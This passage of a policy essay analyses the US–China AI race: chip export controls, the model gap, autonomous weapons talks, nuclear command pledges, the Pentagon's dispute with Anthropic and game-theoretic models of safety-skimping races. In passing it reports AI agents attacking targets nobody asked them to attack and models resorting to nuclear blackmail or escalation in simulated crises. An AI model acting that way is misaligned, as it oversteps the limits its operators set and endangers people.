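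China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January 2027. The wider truce expires on 10 January. China has kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on sales to American military users throughout, so it could quickly tighten supplies again.

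### Chips that China makes, rents and smuggles

Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, expects to ship about 1.5 million of them in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. According to World Journal, Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best, so Huawei's 2026 shipments would equal at most 375,000 of Nvidia's best chips. The research firm Bernstein put China's total AI computing power in 2025 at 14 per cent of America's. Nvidia has lost its Chinese customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero.

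Chinese manufacturers plan to raise output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips, from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. However, SMIC still gets far fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC does. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next training chip by nine months but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind American ones in quality. He said the problem was quantity, which he expected to remain a serious constraint until 2028 and to ease in about five years.

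Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). At a quarter of the total, foreign data centres would add a third to the computing power China has at home, so the November rule could hurt China if officials manage to enforce it.

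Smuggling is much harder for outsiders to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let them buy. If DePue is right, Chinese models are weaker evidence of what Chinese chips can do than the models' developers suggest.

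### How far behind Chinese models are

Several organisations have tried to measure the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026. The table draws on The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* and Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

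| Who measured the gap | Date | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, a US government testing centre | May 2026 | DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind, with the gap widening | The Decoder |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025 | NDTV |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, using LiveBench scores | October 2026 | 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic, a gap of 3 per cent | Mint |
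| Epoch AI, a research organisation | November 2026 | Six to seven months | Ahmed |
| Artificial Analysis, a testing firm | November 2026 | 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one | Ahmed |

(Open-weight models are ones that anybody can download and run.)

The percentages make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. A test can show little difference between two models that both answer more than 80 per cent of it correctly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models had "closed almost completely". In March, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464 on Arena, a site where users compare answers. That difference of 39 points implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Some analysts called it a gap of 2.7 per cent, but Arena's ratings work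 like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores is meaningful.

Measures in months are more useful here because they show roughly how long a lead would last. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of fourteen. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes how the gap appeared to narrow in July 2026, when Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came third on Artificial Analysis's index. By November, American companies had widened their lead again. The United States therefore still leads by about its average margin since 2023, though outsiders cannot compare the companies' unreleased models.

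### Denial and self-reliance

If the chip controls have set off a security dilemma, China should be building substitutes faster than it otherwise would have and looking for ways to hurt the United States in return. It has done both, but the controls don't fully explain its drive for self-reliance, which began before them. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and announced ambitious self-sufficiency targets in 2015. The controls mainly changed what Chinese companies wanted to buy. In late 2024, Nvidia still supplied most of the AI chips that Chinese cloud companies used. Since then, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed large orders with Huawei, which give it money and experience for its next chips.

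The H200 episode suggests that loosening the controls does not reverse their effects. China had little reason to depend again on a supplier that Washington could cut off at any time. Its leaders may also have wanted independence all along and welcomed the controls as a way to make reluctant companies switch. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned large AI users that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. Either way, selling more American chips now would probably do little to slow China's chipmakers.

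A security dilemma should also make it harder for the two governments to deal with each other, but the evidence for this is mixed. They kept their truce through the November dispute, and their presidents met in Shenzhen days after the new rule came out. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Each country can badly damage the other's industry, and both have become more careful as a result. This is a kind of deterrence, but it limits only their use of trade restrictions against each other, and neither country has agreed to limit its AI in return for chips or minerals.

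The controls may also make a later agreement on AI harder to verify. Inspectors can count AI hardware more easily than software, and when China bought its chips from Nvidia, the company's sales records gave outsiders a rough idea of how many China had. Americans have no records they could trust for chips that Huawei makes or smugglers deliver.

### Whether the lead buys time for safety

Supporters of the controls answer that a longer lead lets American companies work more carefully. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies slow down so that safety research could keep up. He was worried that AI was helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he also argued that democracies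 could slow down only by as much as they led China, so he wanted to keep the lead as large as possible.

This argument predicts that denial will lengthen the lead, or at least preserve it, and that the leader will use the time for safety. Only the claim about preserving the lead has much support so far. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, relays an estimate from the Institute for Progress that America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute, the computation that goes into building a model, should give it a lead of about 13 months. In practice the lead is about 6.5 months, because Chinese companies recover half of it through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. (China's embassy has called such accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.)

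A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount, each adds about 1.6 months to America's lead after accounting for distillation. Another doubling would then add about 1.6 months more, whereas stopping distillation would add more than six. If the estimate is roughly right, the controls have probably kept the lead from shrinking, but tightening them further would not extend it by much.

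How much time a lead can buy is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of the pace that its rival keeps up. The rival draws level after

L/(1 − f) months.

In that time the leader makes f × L/(1 − f) months' worth of progress at the old pace, so it gains L months. With a seven-month lead, it could stop for seven months or go at half speed for fourteen, and gain seven months either way. That is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Even the 13-month lead that the United States might have without distillation would only just reach a year. The leader could gain more if its rival depended on copying it, because the rival would then slow down too.

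The American government has shown little interest in giving up any of its lead to slow down. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal because the United States had to stay ahead of China, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, which Dafoe founded, suspects that people will always find another Chinese advantage to fear. People often point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of it and electricity cannot replace missing chips.

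A much larger American lead could create a different danger by alarming China. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might see a lead long enough for America to slow down safely as the start of a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival merely to stop its AI programme, but think one might take the risk if it saw the other's AI improving explosively.

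Combining controls with an appeal for restraint has also made the appeal less credible in China, because it is hard to persuade a rival that a slowdown serves everybody's safety while arguing that the rival must stay behind. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

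### Superintelligence or wide adoption

Both arguments depend on what China wants. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. China's official plans mostly concern putting AI to use. In August 2025 its State Council published an "AI+" plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services. The plan aims for more than 90 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030 but sets no target for superintelligence. The gap in projected spending also supports this conclusion. Goldman Sachs projected that the largest American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

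Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek says it aims to build AI with general human abilities, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence. But the closest thing to an official call for a race came from the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended developing human-level AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

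The chip shortage makes China's behaviour hard to interpret. A government with no interest in superintelligence would concentrate on adoption, but so would one that wanted superintelligence and had a seventh of its rival's computing power. If Liang is right about when the shortage will ease, China's choices in the early 2030s will be much better evidence of its aims. Until then, American officials risk provoking the race they fear if they assume that China is seeking superintelligence, and underestimating its ambition if they assume that it isn't.

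### Who gains from talk of a race

Some researchers think technology companies have done much to create the idea of a race. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors that describes "technology actors as power brokers" in the contest. Ó hÉigeartaigh has also written a chapter on the race called "The most dangerous fiction". Qian uses the phrase "but China" for arguments that China's AI progress is a reason not to regulate American companies. When Kimi K3 did well in July 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said it showed that the United States must not slow down AI development with excessive regulation. When American companies were comfortably ahead in September, Trump cited their lead as a reason not to slow down.

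Companies have used the race to support opposing policies. Nvidia opposed the January 2025 rule on the grounds that "America wins through innovation, competition and by sharing our technologies", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Anthropic argues in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls protect their lead. Each company's position suits its business, since Nvidia would earn billions from Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models.

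The export controls have kept China short of computing power and have also given its chipmakers a protected market, so Anthropic and Nvidia both have sound evidence. Anthropic can point out that Chinese companies still complain of too few chips and that the American lead has lasted, while Nvidia can point out that Huawei now has most of the Chinese customers Nvidia lost.

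## Autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, according to the working definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by an expert group that meets at the United Nations in Geneva. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its operator chooses the targets and when to strike them. No person approves each strike by an autonomous weapon, and whoever switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

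### Why speed removes the human

Human approval takes time, so an enemy that doesn't require it can shoot first. The Pentagon long preferred to keep a person "in the loop", meaning that a weapon could not fire until someone approved. Dafoe quotes Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who wrote in 2018 that even the policy's supporters in the Pentagon concede that they cannot have human control when a response must be instant.

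A hypothetical duel shows how strong the pressure to automate is. Two air-defence units detect each other at the same moment, and whichever fires first wins. An automated unit takes two seconds on average to fire, and a unit that waits for an officer takes ten. If the times vary at random (with an exponential distribution), the automated unit wins 10/(10 + 2), or 83 per cent, of the duels. Automating therefore raises a unit's chance of winning from 50 to 83 per cent if the enemy keeps its officer, and from 17 to 50 per cent if it doesn't. Each side gains by automating whatever the other does, but once both have automated, each has a 50 per cent chance again.

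They are also in more danger, because machines can make mistakes faster than people can correct them. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped wipe nearly a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. Prices began to recover after a futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Dafoe borrows the term "flash war" from military analyst Paul Scharre for a similar spiral between armed forces, in which, under anarchy, no higher authority can make both sides pause.

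Suppose one side's sensors mistake an accident for an attack once every ten years, and an officer catches nine in ten such errors. If the first side's officer fires, the other side's officer may still recognise the shot as a mistake. With officers on both sides, the chance of accidental war is 0.1 per cent a year. It rises to 1 per cent if one side automates the decision to fire and to 10 per cent if both do.

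Whether a state should automate then depends on how likely it thinks a deliberate war is. Suppose winning such a war is worth 100 more than losing it, and an accidental war leaves each side 100 worse off.

| Yearly chance of deliberate war | Benefit of automating | Cost of automating first | Cost of automating second | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 9 | Both keep their officers |
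| 5% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 9 | Each wants to be the only one to automate |
| 30% | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | Both automate |

At 30 per cent the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, since both automate even though both would be better off keeping officers. At 5 per cent they are playing Chicken. Once one state automates, the other does better to hold back, so each has a reason to automate first. Whether the same weapons lead to restraint or a race depends on how much the two governments fear war. An accident cannot start a war between two states that are already fighting, so only the benefit of automating matters to them.

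An officer may also be a poorer check than these figures assume. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Soldiers had approved the shot, but they had very little time and had been trained to trust the system. Dafoe expects speed to matter even more in cyberwar, where a malfunctioning program could affect a great many networks at once.

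### Autonomy in current wars

In Ukraine, jamming has probably encouraged autonomy more than the need for fast reactions has. At the start of the war, most small attack drones depended on a radio link, which both armies learned to jam. Manufacturers responded with software that takes over the end of the attack if the link fails, steering the drone towards a target its pilot has already chosen. They also connected drones to their pilots with many kilometres of optical fibre, which jammers cannot block. Military pressure therefore doesn't lead only to autonomy, since the fibre keeps a person in control throughout the attack. But a cable can snag or break, and an army short of soldiers has good reason to want drones that don't each need a pilot.

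Outsiders cannot tell how often a machine also chooses the target. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, mentions concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but these weapons vary in how autonomous they are. A News notes that public information often does not show how involved a person was in a particular attack. The wars are therefore good evidence that armies adopt autonomous functions under pressure, but they don't reliably show how autonomous the weapons have become.

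The clearer reports of AI use in the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran concern AI that helps to plan operations. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to support its operations there. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that China's Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, cited AI-directed strikes in that war as evidence that AI now plays a key role on the battlefield. Chen's ministry may have its own reasons to stress the threat. Still, if a model proposes targets faster than officers can check them, an army can keep its rule requiring human approval while that approval becomes less and less of a safeguard.

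### The talks in Geneva

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The members have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

Support for binding rules grew in 2026. According to the peace organisation WILPF, the number of states ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during one week of talks. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September, but the report left open whether the rules would be binding. In November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries asked the convention's review conference to start negotiating a treaty. About 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and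 Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks.

Early on 21 November the delegates reached a compromise under which the experts will write an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts' earlier mandate was only to formulate "elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

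Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, which is a little surprising because it depends so heavily on drones. But a ban that also bound Russia might have served Ukraine well, and Ukraine could safely support a ban that Russia was likely to block.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions do not bind states. In October 2026, 163 states supported a committee resolution calling for a treaty. They could negotiate one without the objectors, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the states most afraid of attack may be the least likely to stay in such a ban.

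Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. An inspector could find a camera and a processor in a drone, but drones also use these to navigate, and an army could add autonomy with a software update. The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. After a strike, investigators could at least look for violations of the ban on targeting people, whereas wreckage seldom shows whether anybody approved the attack.

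The United States took a less demanding approach in 2023 with a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The declaration permits autonomous weapons, but states that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

### Promises about nuclear launch

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly called for human control of nuclear command systems, but Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution,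 because they thought its vague wording might restrict their military development.

Presidents Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least in the American account. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which actions count as major, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Seven weeks before the meeting, US Secretary of War Pete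 Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

| Measure | Who joined | What binds them | How others might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons convention talks | 128 member states | No new rules yet, though the laws of war apply | No procedure yet |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (2026) | 163 states, at the committee stage | Nothing | It only calls for negotiations |
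| US-led declaration (2023) | More than 50 states, without China or Russia | A political promise | An accident or a leak |
| General Assembly resolution on nuclear command (2025) | No nuclear-armed state | Nothing | No procedure |
| US–China statement (2024) | The United States and China | A political promise | Spying or a leak |
| Trump–Xi understanding (2026) | The United States and China | A spoken understanding that they describe differently | Neither has said |

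In September 2026 the two countries also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks treats these as confidence-building measures, which can reduce the risk of accidental escalation without limiting anyone's weapons. For example, if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the affected country might have minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered it. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for such cases and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same phrase to justify different levels of autonomy.

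### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Companies that supply AI to a military can also try to limit how it is used by contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for tools with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to employ Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses".

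The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. The company argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. He said that if it did not drop the limits within three days, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from military work, or use an emergency production law to compel it to supply Claude without them. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

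OpenAI signed an agreement for all lawful purposes within hours. It kept its models on cloud networks, which should keep them out of weapons. But The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* notes that OpenAI asked for human "responsibility" for the use of force, which a government can assign after a strike, whereas Anthropic had wanted human "oversight". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". By May, the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies for "lawful operational use", according to Valinsky (2026), in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that several suppliers have said the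 military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws, and courts have ruled in opposite ways on the two exclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that the supplier's motive did not matter, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now use the label against any contractor that enforced limits it disliked. Anthropic has asked the full court to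 rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The courts also described Anthropic's limits differently. Lin wrote that the military usage policy was purely contractual, because the company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor alter a model after delivering it. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a supplier that can't change a delivered model has still shaped what it will refuse to do. With only a contract, Anthropic would probably not learn of a breach, because only the military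 could see one. Training can prevent some breaches without anyone watching, but the same refusals worry a commander who needs the system to work.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the government's case that a supplier of critical technology should not control how the military lawfully uses it. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights. That is a good argument for changing suppliers, which Anthropic offered to help with, but a weaker one for penalising a supplier that refuses.

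Anthropic has kept its promise and estimates that doing so has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But it could not hold the military to that promise, because the military had other suppliers. If eight companies were each independently 80 per cent likely to refuse a demand, the chance that all of them would refuse is only 17 per cent. Unlike rival states, these companies have a government above them that could enforce a common limit, but in this case the government used its authority against a company that had set its own limit. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human responsibility and judgement in military AI, but Congress has passed neither.

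### Whether AI could reduce mistakes

AI might also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that very capable AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the emotions and errors of judgement that have distorted human decisions. But they also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks that AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Pravda.Ru cites research from King's College London in which advanced models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Simulations with nothing at stake are weak evidence about a system that a military had tested for years, but they are a reason not to assume that machines would be calmer than people.

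The most plausible benefit of AI in nuclear command is better warning of attack, though greater accuracy would also make people trust the warnings more. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack is one in a million on any day, and a warning system that never misses an attack gives a false alarm once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. An alarm then has only a 1 per cent chance of being real, and a sensible officer will doubt it. If AI makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, an alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real. If the likelihood that leaders launch matches the chance that the alarm is real, mistaken launches would fall from one every 2,700 years or so to one every 5,500, so a hundredfold reduction in false alarms would only halve mistaken launches. Leaders who refused to launch on warning would avoid this problem, provided that their forces could survive an attack.

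### Why launch is easier than the battlefield

Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear launch than over battlefield weapons, mainly because they give up less by doing so. A state whose submarines can survive an attack gains almost nothing by launching a few minutes sooner, and a mistaken launch could destroy it, so it has good reason to keep humans in charge whatever its rivals do. National leaders also have a personal interest in keeping so much power in their own hands. Launching a nuclear weapon is also a single, rare decision that is easy to describe in a short sentence, while armies add autonomy to other weapons gradually, perhaps starting with navigation and then moving to tracking and target selection.

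The nuclear promises are therefore weak evidence that rivals can restrain AI when restraint means giving up something valuable. They also leave out a great deal. The Arms Control Association, in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". According to The Straits Times, Lora Saalman of SIPRI sees signs that the United States and China are both integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. A president with a few minutes to act on a machine's assessment would still make the decision, but might have no way to check the assessment.

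A state that doubted its weapons could survive an attack would give up more by making the promise. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, which Western analysts call the "dead hand", so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. If AI makes submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, more states will have a reason to want to launch faster than human decisions allow, though Fearon expects countermeasures to protect these weapons.

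## How much risk racing states would accept

A government racing to deploy a dangerous technology has to decide how much safety to give up for speed. Skipping some testing may let it finish sooner, but this raises the risk of an accident, and the worst accidents would harm its rivals too. Several researchers have modelled this choice, and their answers range from no risk at all to a disaster that is more likely than not, mostly because they make different assumptions about things nobody has measured.

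### The war of attrition

Dafoe begins with the war of attrition, a contest in which two players accept growing losses until one gives up and the other takes the prize. A nuclear crisis can work like this, with each government letting the danger of war rise in the hope that the other will back down. Dafoe cites a result from auction theory that each player's losses are, on average, a third of the prize's average value. He imagines a leader for whom winning the AI race would be as much better than the status quo as nuclear war would be worse. Dafoe concludes that such a leader should be willing to accept up to a 33 per cent chance of nuclear war in the race.

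To see where the third comes from, suppose that the prize is worth v to a player, that v is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that neither player knows the other's v. Players with higher values hold out longer. So when a player with value v is about to quit, the rival's value must lie between v and 1, and the chance that it lies within the next small step, dv, is dv/(1 − v). Holding out through that step is therefore worth v × dv/(1 − v). Adding up these amounts from 0 to v gives the most that the player should pay:

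−ln(1 − v) − v.

The contest ends when the first player quits, so both bear the lower of the two limits. The lower limit averages 1/6, a third of the average prize of 1/2.

Individual contests can go much further than the average. A player who values the prize at 0.5 quits after paying 0.19, but one who values it at 0.9 will pay up to 1.40, which is more than the prize is worth. Continuing is still rational, because the player can't recover what it has already paid. *The Sealed-Bid War of Attrition*, a tutorial, compares this contest with an auction in which both players pay their own bids. The average payment is the same, but outcomes vary more in the war of attrition.

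The fraction differs in other contests. If both players know that the prize is worth the same to each of them, each spends half its value on average and wins half the time, so the expected gain is zero. In a standard lobbying contest, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two players then each spend a quarter of the prize's value, or half in total.

All of these fractions are average private costs, so treating one as "a 33% chance of nuclear war" is imprecise. A player who pays 0.19 in an auction loses exactly that amount and still collects the prize if it wins. When a state runs a 19 per cent risk of war, it loses nothing if war is avoided, but if war comes it loses nearly everything, its rival suffers too, and nobody collects the prize.

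Reworking the three contests with a shared risk changes the answers. The reworking assumes, as Dafoe does, that winning is on average as good as war is bad, and that the loser stays at the status quo.

| Contest | Average private cost to each player, as a share of the average prize | Chance of war if the players share the risk |
|---|---|---|
| War of attrition, values private | 1/3 | 21% |
| War of attrition, values known and equal | 1/2 | 33% |
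| Lobbying contest | 1/4 | 25% |

The 33 per cent figure is the easiest to check. If the danger of war is 1 per cent a week while both states stay in, and the prize is as good as war is bad, a state will stay another week only if its rival has at least a 1 per cent chance of quitting that week. In equilibrium, war and each state's surrender are then equally likely in any week, so war comes first one time in three. Dafoe's number fits a contest in which both sides know what the prize is worth, but the contest he took it from gives 21 per cent.

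It is also an average rather than a ceiling. With private values, a state that thought winning was 1.8 times as good as war was bad would stay in the race until the total risk reached 94 per cent, if its rival never quit. Each small increase in risk would look worthwhile to the state, even though it would never accept the whole risk in one step.

How much risk racing states would accept depends most on how much their leaders value winning. If winning is worth g times the loss from war, and both sides know it, the chance of war is g/(g + 2). That comes to 5 per cent if winning is a tenth as good as war is bad, and 50 per cent if it is twice as good. Rendall and colleagues likewise think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A government that describes the AI race as a matter of national survival in effect raises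 the value it places on winning.

### Skimping on safety

Unlike a war of attrition, an AI race might remain dangerous after one side quits, because the danger comes from the winner's own technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race and is the usual starting point for later work.

In their model, n teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind whose AI works, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's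 success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings in εse/µ. But it also makes disaster more likely by ε whenever the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

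s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ at 2, e at 1 and two teams, s is exactly 1 and there is no risk. With five teams s falls to 0.4, leaving a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Each team is now less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

The model also has versions in which each team knows only its own capability, or everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

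| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and adding teams usually increases it. But adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to a little over 1 per cent.

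More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities tends to increase the danger. For example, if two bitter rivals have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and neither knows either figure, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.75, because its rival's capability could be almost anything. If both capabilities are public, the weaker one abandons safety, and the stronger one chooses 0.3, the most it can choose and still stay ahead. The chance of disaster is zero in the first case, 25 per cent in the second and 70 per cent in the third.

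Governments can hardly avoid learning how good their own AI is, and the zeros in the table depend on the value of µ. With µ at 1 instead of 2, two completely ignorant teams of bitter rivals would still accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The results therefore don't show that governments should keep themselves ignorant. The contest between the United States and China probably resembles the public version for AI models that companies have released and the private version for unreleased ones.

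### When luck matters

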